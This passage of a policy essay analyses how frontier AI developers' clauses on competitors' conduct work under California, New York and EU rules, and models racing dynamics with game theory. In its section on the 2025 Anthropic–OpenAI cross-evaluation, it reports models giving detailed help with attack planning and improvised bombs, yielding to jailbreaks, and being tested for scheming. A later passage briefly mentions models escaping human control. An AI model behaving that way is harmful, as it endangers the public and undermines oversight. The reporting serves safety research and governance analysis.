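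If OpenAI ever used section 4.3, it would still have to satisfy a legal document in which it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. That document makes no exception for careless rivals. The promise is looser than it seems, because OpenAI also lists "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models" among its sources for assessing risk, so it could take a rival's model into account without mentioning an exception.

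The separation also affects the conditions in section 4.3. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards below a rival's, it would break the promise in its Preparedness Framework to remain more protective. Whether it would also violate SB 53 depends on whether the law covers that framework. OpenAI has designated only the newer document, but the statutory definition of a frontier AI framework, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that description, and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

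California could therefore argue that both are binding. OpenAI would probably answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has named the one that counts. OpenAI's answer seems somewhat stronger, since treating every voluntary document as enforceable would discourage companies from promising more than the law requires. But the ban on misleading statements would still apply if OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't.

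### One safeguard lowered in three ways

Suppose a developer is subject to all three sets of rules, and its legal framework requires identity checks before anyone can use a model's advanced biology capabilities. A rival releases an equally capable model without such checks, and the developer starts to lose customers. On 1 March 2027, the developer drops its own checks.

If the developer's framework already contains a clause like section 4.3, and the developer has met every condition in it, then it has complied with its framework without amending it. In California and New York, it would owe no penalty and no justification beyond what the clause requires. It would be in breach if it failed to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously or didn't acknowledge the change. Putting the clause in a framework required by law therefore lets a state enforce the clause's conditions.

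Without such a clause, the developer could amend its framework on 1 March and then drop the checks. Under California law, it would have until 31 March to publish the new version and its reasons, and New York's rules are similar. An accurate statement that customers can get the same help elsewhere would probably be enough of a reason. For up to 30 days, the public might be reading a framework that the developer no longer follows.

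If the developer simply drops the checks, it breaches its framework. California could seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. It isn't settled whether several weeks without checks would count as one violation or many. Amending the framework on 20 March would not excuse the previous 19 days, and telling the public in the meantime that the checks were still in place would be another violation.

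In Europe, dropping the checks would probably undermine the developer's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, so in all three cases the developer would have to reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office. A clause or an amendment would show that the developer had followed its own procedure, but the Commission could still find the model's risk too high.

### What a clause adds when amendment is easy

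A developer can amend its framework by doing little more than publishing an explanation, so a relaxation clause gives it hardly any new legal freedom. A strict clause may even leave it with less freedom. A developer that used section 4.3 as part of a legal framework would have to stay above its rival's level of safety and share evidence that it does. If it amended the framework instead, it could lower the safeguard further and would only have to explain why.

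The main practical advantage of a clause over an amendment is that fewer people have to agree. OpenAI presents material updates to its legal framework to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of its Irish company. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy. An executive can make an operational decision under an existing clause without starting such a process, unless the clause itself requires approval. A clause also lets a developer act immediately without risking a breach while it prepares an amendment.

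Announcing an exception in advance also has a non-legal benefit, because the developer can later use the exception and still say that it kept its word. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, critics accused it of breaking promises, even though it had always reserved the right to make changes. They would have had less reason to complain if Anthropic had prominently explained an exception clause from the start.

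The comparisons that Google DeepMind and Microsoft use are more useful to a developer than a strict clause or an amendment. A company that finds its planned safeguards sufficient because similar models are available hasn't departed from its framework or modified it, so California's 30-day rule doesn't apply. The company also doesn't have to meet a minimum standard tied to the rival. A transparency report might mention the comparison, but SB 53 doesn't specifically require the company to explain how much difference it made.

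The American laws therefore favour vague comparisons over clauses like OpenAI's. A state could correct this by requiring developers to disclose whenever a competitor's model has led them to accept weaker safeguards, whichever provision they used. Anthropic already promises something close to this in its Risk Reports, so the requirement would be workable.

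## Establishing what a rival has done

A developer that cites a rival's conduct, whether under a clause or in a looser comparison, first has to find out what the rival has done. Competitors keep many of the relevant facts secret, so a clause's effect often depends on what the clause requires when the developer doesn't know them.

### What outsiders can see

The clauses call for four kinds of knowledge about a rival:

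| What a developer must know | Clauses that depend on it | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | All | System cards, tests of released models | Models used only inside the company |
| Safeguards | Relaxation and matching clauses | Refusals, published descriptions, evaluators' reports, incidents | Most monitoring, security of the weights, controls on staff |
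| Lead | Lead-dependent delay, stop-and-assist clause | Release dates, scores of public models | Current training runs and schedules |
| Intentions | Stop-and-assist clause | Policies, public statements, costly decisions | Private plans |

Developers often disclose their models' capabilities themselves. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards, usually includes results on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, so competitors did not have to work that out. But each company uses its own thresholds, so a rival would still have to determine how OpenAI's rating corresponds to its own.

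If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model and train it to stop refusing requests. Outsiders can then measure its capabilities almost as well as the developer can, and they know the developer can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copy. This makes a downloadable model the easiest case to prove under OpenAI's relaxation clause. When a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can still test refusals through its public interface, but they can't find out whether the company reviews suspicious accounts.

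Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent evaluators such as METR, can learn more when a developer gives them access, but the developers that most need checking may be the least willing to agree. Incidents can reveal information without anyone's consent. For example, the attack on Hugging Face exposed the abilities of an unreleased OpenAI model and a gap in the company's monitoring.

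### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only for its own work. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high, but they suggest that Anthropic's best model was far ahead of anything a competitor could test.

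Unreleased models also make a rival's rate of progress hard to estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

Small errors in judging a rival's progress matter because leads are short. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company that compares its own internal model with a competitor's public one could easily think it is ahead when it isn't.

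Even a company with all of its own data can be slow to recognise how fast it is moving. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic revised its account across three versions of its investor prospectus. In October it warned that it might identify a significant acceleration only after the fact. In early November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, which its policy uses to define a "highly capable" model. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

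Anthropic may therefore meet, or nearly meet, the part of its first scenario that concerns its own models. Whether it must delay under that scenario now depends on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Such evidence will be rare if the leading developers are a few months apart and each has models the others haven't seen.

Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Competitors would learn about such a model fairly quickly if Anthropic made the determination promptly. But to judge its own lead, Anthropic would need its rivals to make and keep a similar promise.

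### The tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of dangerous behaviour and published the results together on 27 August. This is the closest two frontier developers have come to checking each other directly.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An AI agent built on Claude invented difficult situations and played the users in conversations of up to 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the behaviour, nearly always without being told which model it was scoring. The researchers judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, although o4-mini did worse on misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than the researchers expected. With instructions that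 encouraged cooperation, these two models gave detailed help with planning attacks and making improvised bombs, often after a simple request.

OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful. On tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

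The exercise showed that a competitor can find weaknesses through a public interface, and OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run. But the results could not have triggered either company's clauses. Both teams studied what the models were inclined to do, not whether any of them had crossed a capability threshold. Each company had also relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could run its tests, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on the safeguards a rival actually uses.

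The exercise did not cover much of what the clauses require. Neither company inspected the other's security or internal models, and Anthropic could not use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, which didn't work with its testing tools, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The tests also needed the tested company's cooperation, and a careless rival could suspend the tester's account or refuse to relax its filters.

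### What happens when nobody knows

OpenAI's section 4.3 and Anthropic's first two scenarios all require good evidence about rivals, but a lack of evidence has opposite effects for the two companies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it may lower its safeguards, so it must keep them if it can't tell. Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful, so it doesn't have to delay if it can't tell.

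The two rules also create different incentives to investigate rivals. OpenAI has a reason to look for proof that a rival is careless, because finding it could save OpenAI money. Proof that Anthropic's rivals are careful would give Anthropic an added duty, so it has a commercial reason not to look very hard. Appendix A does not require it to search.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's default was the reverse. Under that rule it would have to stop more often, sometimes for no benefit, and if it were only a few months ahead, it could lose its lead through one mistaken delay. Under the present rule, it could instead mistakenly continue with a dangerous model when it had time to make it safer. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the model is, so a strict duty to delay would be easiest to defend for the most dangerous models.

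The default under OpenAI's section 4.2 is less clear. The Safety Advisory Group considers any public evidence of a rival's safeguards, but a secretive rival may provide none. OpenAI does not specify whether the group should then assume that the safeguards are weak. If the group did assume this, a rival's silence alone could make OpenAI's own planned safeguards look sufficient.

### How much a missing safety report proves

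A missing safety report is the most visible sign that a rival may have neglected safety. It is weaker evidence the more often careful companies, or companies with harmless models, also fail to publish one.

Suppose OpenAI initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's new model has High capability and lacks comparable safeguards. Suppose also that safety reports are missing in 90% of such cases and in 30% of all others. These numbers are only an illustration. Of 100 releases, 10 would be dangerous and poorly protected, and 9 of those would have no report. Of the other 90, 27 would have no report either. OpenAI would therefore be right to suspect only 9 of the 36 releases without a report:

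(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

The missing report raises the probability from 10% to 25%, which is a good reason to investigate but far from rigorous confirmation. Suppose an independent test then finds that the model's refusals are weak, a result it gives for 80% of dangerous, poorly protected models and 10% of others. The probability rises to about 73%, leaving more than a one-in-four chance that the suspicion is wrong. The true probability would be below 73% if both signs had the same harmless explanation, such as a small company rushing out a model that isn't very capable.

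Anthropic could not reach a conclusion from the 25% figure either, because a one-in-four chance that a competitor is careless leaves it without strong evidence that the competitor is careful. The same missing report could therefore leave OpenAI without permission to lower its safeguards and Anthropic without a duty to match its rivals.

### Releases that might have counted

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, the day before it adopted section 4.3. It omitted the card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. A few months later, Bowman and colleagues found that the model readily helped with some dangerous requests. A competitor with a clause like OpenAI's would then have had both signs from the example above, a missing report and weak refusals, but no evidence that GPT-4.1 had reached High capability.

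Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, which is similar to a system card, about three weeks later. The card was short and contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google later reported that the model had not reached any of Google's Critical Capability Levels. Those levels differ from OpenAI's thresholds, so OpenAI might have classed the model differently. But a competitor that took the late model card as proof of a dangerous release would probably have been wrong.

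Grok 4 is a stronger candidate. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later, with strong results on tests of biological knowledge. During those six weeks, OpenAI could have tested the model's abilities and refusals, and might have had good grounds to suspect that it was High in biology, but OpenAI could not have seen xAI's security or monitoring. The card described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, so OpenAI could have been wrong if it had concluded in July that xAI had no such safeguards. OpenAI would also have had to show that the filters were not comparable to its own.

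None of these three releases seems to meet OpenAI's trigger on the public evidence. In each case, that evidence would have justified asking the developer questions, and the answers might have settled whether the release met the trigger.

A model can also trigger the clause without being released, but that would be hard to prove. Anthropic's internal models of 2026 are an example. OpenAI rates a model High in AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right about their productivity, its best internal model probably meets that standard. OpenAI requires strong security at this level, so it would also have to show that Anthropic's security was not comparable. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.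 A rival could cite that number as evidence of poor security, but it could also reflect an unusually thorough search.

### When the finding benefits the developer

A developer that judges a rival under these clauses usually benefits from a particular conclusion. It can reach that conclusion without lying, by choosing which tests to run, deciding when it has enough evidence, and resolving ambiguous results in its own favour.

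Since one finding would be enough to invoke the clause, the risk of invoking it by mistake grows with the number of rival releases OpenAI assesses. Suppose its method wrongly identifies a harmless or well-protected release as dangerous 5% of the time. If OpenAI assessed ten such releases in a year, and the errors were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

The 2025 exercise offers some reassurance, because each company published results in which the other's models did better than its own. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's errors. But neither company stood to save money or release a model sooner because of these results. A developer that wanted to lower its safeguards would have less reason to look for errors that made a rival seem careless.

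Anthropic bars organisations and individuals with a financial interest in the company from externally reviewing its Risk Reports. Competitors always have a financial interest in judgements about each other, so a similar rule would bar Anthropic from assessing its rivals.

### What outside confirmation would change

When judging what a developer has done, an independent evaluator has less to gain from the answer than a rival would, and it can see information the developer would never give a rival. METR used confidential research, staff interviews and performance data from unreleased models in its 11-week assessment of Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

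This access let METR challenge Anthropic's conclusion. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two its threshold requires. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that catastrophic risks from its models at that time were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it, so full access did not remove the uncertainty.

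Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic therefore most wants to withhold this evidence from the competitors who need it for their own clauses.

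An evaluator can avoid this problem by sharing a conclusion without the data behind it. For example, it could tell OpenAI that a rival's safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's without describing them. OpenAI would have to trust the evaluator, but it would not have to guess from the rival's public interface. Common measures would make such conclusions easier to compare. OpenAI has proposed one for capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

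Confirmation also has to arrive in time. METR reviewed Anthropic's position as of 15 July but published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Where leads last only a few months, a lead could disappear before such a review is published. Evaluators who work inside a company continuously could report sooner, and Amodei writes that some have begun work at Anthropic. They would need similar access to its competitors before Anthropic could use their findings to decide whether its commitment requires a delay.

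With that access, an evaluator could give Anthropic the strong evidence its second scenario requires. If the evidence showed that every relevant competitor had contained the risk, Anthropic would have to match them and could no longer avoid that duty by not knowing what they had done. For OpenAI, an outside finding could prevent a relaxation based on a mistaken suspicion, but it could also supply the proof that OpenAI now lacks. OpenAI could guard against bias by requiring such a finding before it uses section 4.3, but it would have to add the same requirement to section 4.2 to prevent that section from being used without one.

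## Effects on incentives and on the stability of coordination

With good evidence about rivals, a developer could tell whether a clause applies, but not whether having the clause makes anyone more careful. That depends on what each developer would do if it were sure the others were being careful. If it would be careful too, the main obstacle to coordination is the fear of being the only careful developer. If it would instead exploit their caution, the obstacle is the temptation to do so, which a clause that eases that fear does little to reduce.

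### Fear and temptation

Game theory has a standard model for each case. Two developers each choose once between "safe", which means keeping strong safeguards even if they cause delay, and "fast", which means weakening them to save time and money. The payoffs below, like the numbers in later examples, are illustrative. They cover everything a developer cares about, including profit and avoiding a disaster.

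| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 4 each | 4 each |
| One safe, one fast | 0 for the safe one, 3 for the fast one | 0 for the safe one, 5 for the fast one |
| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, a developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is safe or fast. "Both safe" and "both fast" are both stable because neither developer can gain by changing course alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 1 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both were safe.

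Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, set out when a developer should cooperate. Let p be the probability that the rival is safe. In the assurance game, being safe is worth 4p on average and going fast is worth 3p + (1 − p), so being safe pays if p is at least 1/2. More generally, if a is the payoff when both are safe, b for being safe alone, c for going fast alone and d when both go fast, an assurance game requires a probability of at least

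(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Here d − b is what a developer loses by being safe when its rival isn't, and a − c is what it gains by being safe when its rival is too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a − c is negative, and with the payoffs in the table, no probability is high enough.

Askell and colleagues derive five ways to encourage cooperation from the condition: raising trust, raising a or b, or lowering c or d. A relaxation clause raises b, because it lets a developer that finds itself cooperating alone limit its losses. A matching clause should raise rivals' trust in the developer, since they can expect it to match their precautions.

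### Which game developers are in

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) supports the more hopeful model, arguing that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma because racing is so dangerous that each side would rather cooperate than win. The argument is more convincing for a state, whose survival may be at stake, than for a company. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster that cost the public a hundred times that amount might matter no more to it than one that only bankrupted it.

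In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how the risk of disaster affects whether firms race or keep pace with safety. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what society can handle, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is stable and perpetual racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, as in the assurance game.

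The middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the range is 0.5 to 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls inside it. If its rival will never slow down, a leader that slows down for a while gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer the safe pace.

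Faster safety progress can change which game firms are playing. At a constant risk of 0.3, firms with these profit rates would always race if safety advanced at half of top speed. If it advanced at 80% of top speed, the middle range of risk would run from 0.2 to 0.4, and a safe pace would become possible. Developers that publish their safety research may therefore do more for coordination than any clause could. The model doesn't include this effect because its firms can't speed up safety themselves.

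The temptation to cut safety also depends on how much speed a developer gains by doing so. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. By the model's formula, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% against an equally capable rival that holds back, if technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If uncertainty is higher (0.5), the chance rises only to 57%. A developer has less reason to cut safety when luck will probably decide the race.

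Two developers may also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose one thinks a disaster is likely and has the payoffs of the assurance game, while the other thinks the danger is exaggerated and has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The second goes fast whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it goes fast too, and it sees its rival's carelessness as bad faith even though the cause is a different estimate of the risk. Shared evidence about the danger might resolve that disagreement, but a clause about conduct can't.

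### When a relaxation clause helps

Suppose a developer in the assurance game adopts a relaxation clause that raises its payoff for being the only safe one from 0 to 0.8. The minimum probability of a safe rival at which it will choose to be safe falls from 1/2 to 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 1/6. The developer can now start out safe even if it thinks its rival will probably go fast. If the rival understands this, it has more reason to expect a safe partner and so to be safe itself. In this game, the clause therefore makes it more likely that both developers keep their safeguards, even though it permits the developer that adopts it to lower them.

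The effect is smaller if the clause is hard to use. If confirming the rival's conduct takes so long that the clause recovers just 0.2, the minimum falls only to 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or 44%. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, so its clause gives the company less reassurance.

A looser standard would have a different drawback. A developer that assesses ten rival releases a year and wrongly condemns a harmless one 5% of the time has a 60% chance of making no false finding in one year and a 36% chance of making none in two. If a rival counts any relaxation as going fast and needs to be at least 50% sure of a safe partner, those odds could satisfy it for one year but not for two. A clause that is easy to trigger could therefore alarm other developers even as it reassures the one that holds it.

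False findings do less damage if the developer can reverse them. Askell and colleagues note that in repeated games, some forgiveness keeps a misunderstanding from turning into lasting distrust. A clause could provide such forgiveness by clearly restoring the old safeguards once the rival improved or the accusation proved wrong, but OpenAI's section 4.3 does not.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same clause does not change a developer's best choice in a single round. Even with a payoff of 0.8 for being safe alone, going fast yields 1 more against a safe rival and 0.2 more against a fast one. Only the prospect of a rival's response in later rounds can make being safe worthwhile.

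### Detection delay and the floor

Developers face the same choice with every new model, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, meaning a benefit one period from now is worth 90% of the same benefit today. If both stay safe forever, each gets 4 per period, for a total discounted payoff of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

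Now suppose one of them secretly goes fast. It gets 5 per period until its rival detects this after L periods and goes fast too, and 1 per period from then on. In total this is worth

50 − 40 × 0.9ᴸ

which is no more than 40 as long as L is 13 or less. Cheating doesn't pay if the rival finds out within 13 periods.

This calculation assumes that the rival drops its safeguards completely, which a relaxation clause with a floor doesn't allow. If the floor on the rival's safeguards means the cheating developer still gets 3.5 per period after detection, cheating is worth 50 − 15 × 0.9ᴸ, and the rival has to detect it within 3 periods to deter it. If the cheating developer still gets 3.9, even detection after a single period is too late. The floor protects the public once a developer has cheated, but it also makes cheating more attractive.

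If a period is one month, the limit falls from over a year to a single quarter. METR's review of Anthropic, which appeared almost four months after the date it assessed, would have been quick enough without the floor and slightly too late with it. (A factor of 0.9 a month values a benefit a year away at 28% of its present worth, which suits a developer that expects the race to be decided soon.)

Removing the floor would still be a mistake. Without it, developers would be holding each other to their commitments by threatening to endanger the public, and a developer that cares about safety would hesitate to carry out that threat. Rivals who know this may not be deterred. Making such threats believable is also dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could use them for extortion and brinkmanship, and a company with a credible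 plan to lower its safeguards could do the same to a rival or a government.

A better response would penalize the cheat without weakening anyone's safeguards. If public exposure drove away enough customers to reduce the cheat's payoff after detection from 3.5 to 3, the limit would rise from 3 periods to 6. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly could have this effect.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result about delay in their more detailed model. In the middle range of risk, firms can keep to a safe pace only if they detect each other's hidden progress soon enough. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it even if its rival then starts racing too. When the risk is low, no detection is fast enough to prevent secret racing, and when it is high, firms can keep to a safe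 pace however long detection takes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

In the model, firms deter each other by racing at top speed forever after any breach. None of the actual clauses commits a developer to this. Anthropic's promises of delay come closest, because they lapse completely when their conditions fail and leave the company free to proceed. A promise that lapses completely deters rivals more than a relaxation clause that stops at a floor, but only if they believe that Anthropic has been holding back and could move faster once the promise lapses.

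### Whether relaxing leaves the total risk unchanged

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether it can meet that condition depends on how easily attackers can switch to a careless rival's model.

Suppose 1,000 attempts to misuse AI models are split equally between developers A and B. A blocks 99% of them and B blocks 50%, so 5 attempts succeed with A's model and 250 with B's, for a total of 255. A then cites B's weak safeguards and lowers its own blocking rate to 60%, which is still higher than B's.

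| Attackers who start with A's model | Successes before | Successes after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None can switch to B | 255 | 450 | 76% |
| 80% switch to B | 451 | 490 | 9% |
| All switch to B | 500 | 500 | 0% |

A's decision is harmless only in the bottom row. Even if four out of five attackers switch, the decision leads to 39 more successful attacks. A also has to estimate the share of attackers who will switch before it changes anything.

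*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), gives several reasons to doubt that every attacker would switch to B's less protected model. Some attackers won't know which model has the weakest protections and will try the most famous one. Others may find B's model hard to use, especially if they have to run it on their own computers. Even attackers who can switch without any effort can combine two models with different strengths, in which case A's weaker safeguards give them something that B's model alone did not.

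Each additional poorly controlled model adds to the risk of accidents, even if attackers can easily switch between models. Williams and colleagues point out that if one such model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double the chance of an escape. The two might also interact and make each other more dangerous. Harm from relying on bad medical advice grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, whichever company they choose.

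Other industries also measure risk against a baseline, but usually a more demanding one. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had a higher passenger death rate.

They also compare the reasoning behind these clauses to a legal problem. A worker was employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine can truthfully argue that he would have become ill even if he had never worked there. Some courts hold every mine liable anyway, because otherwise none would be responsible for an illness they caused together. A developer that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them might find it especially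 hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Total risk can rise a lot even if each developer accurately assesses its own effect. Suppose five developers lower their safeguards in turn, and each raises the total risk by 4%, which it considers too little to be meaningful. Each measures its effect against the level the previous developer left, so the total rises by 22% (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company's defection sets off many others at once. The gradual increase is harder to notice because no single decision looks like a breach.

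A fixed baseline would stop the accumulation. If developers agreed to keep total risk no more than 5% above its level on a particular date, the first relaxation would be allowed, but the second would not, because it would bring the total increase to 8.2%. Developers would have to use a common measure of total risk, though, and decide who could use the allowance.

### The slide towards the least careful developer

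When OpenAI published its clause, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". How far safeguards could fall depends on the developer with the weakest ones. Suppose four developers block 99%, 90%, 80% and 50% of misuse attempts, and all have a clause like OpenAI's. If the total-risk condition didn't stop them, the first three could each drop to 51%. The fourth could not respond by lowering its own safeguards, because no rival's would be weaker.

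A floor that requires a developer to keep stronger safeguards than its rival therefore stops the decline near the level of the least careful company, and two developers with such clauses can't keep undercutting each other. But if a fifth developer enters the market and blocks only 20%, the minimum for the others drops to just above 20%. Unless the clauses require developers to restore their old safeguards when a careless company improves or closes down, the level falls more easily than it rises.

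*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a similar slide can happen without any such clause. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

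If no team knows any team's capability, each will settle on

s = μ / (e × n)

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others until nobody gains by going further, a process that Armstrong and colleagues call a "ratchet effect". Halving the enmity among five teams brings the chance of disaster down from 80% to 60%.

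More recent work also finds that the number of competitors matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Many of the other models can't address this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have more.

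The percentages from *Racing to the Precipice* are not forecasts. The race in its model has a single finish, which probably overstates the pressure on companies, since they release new AI models every few months and can recover from coming second. On the other hand, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company in fourth place can also have an accident. In the model, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners.

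In the model, disaster can become more likely when the teams learn each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes more risks if it discovers a close rival. For two teams with μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that openness makes restraint easier.

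The teams in the older model learn how strong their rivals are, but they choose only once and so can't respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, keep watching each other, so a firm tempted to race has to expect a response. This suggests that the clauses' effects depend on what developers reveal. News that a competitor is close behind can end Anthropic's duty to delay, while evidence that the competitor has strong safeguards can create a duty to match them. Disclosing capabilities but not safeguards could therefore do more harm than disclosing both.

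There is a little evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people competed in pairs over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

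The researchers had expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the main analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to play less safely, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

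These findings came from unplanned analyses, so they need confirmation. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer's accident can harm its rivals and the public. Still, the results fit the idea of a ratchet better than the view that developers will become careful once the danger is great enough. They also give some reason to think matching clauses could work, because players were more likely to switch to a safe choice after their opponent had made one.

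### How one outsider can disable a matching clause

Matching clauses can strengthen safeguards across developers. Suppose three developers block 40%, 60% and 80% of misuse attempts, and each has to match the best of the others. All three end up at 80%. If one then starts blocking 90%, the others have to follow, so its customers can't avoid the stricter safeguards by switching to either of them. This reduces the main deterrent to improving safeguards alone, which is the risk of losing customers.

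Anthropic's matching clause for highly capable models has this effect only if all relevant competitors are careful. In the earlier example of five competitors, each 90% likely to be careful, requiring only four to be careful would raise the chance that the condition holds from 59% to 92%. If one of the five will never be careful, the "all" condition can never hold, but the four-of-five condition would still have a 66% chance of holding.

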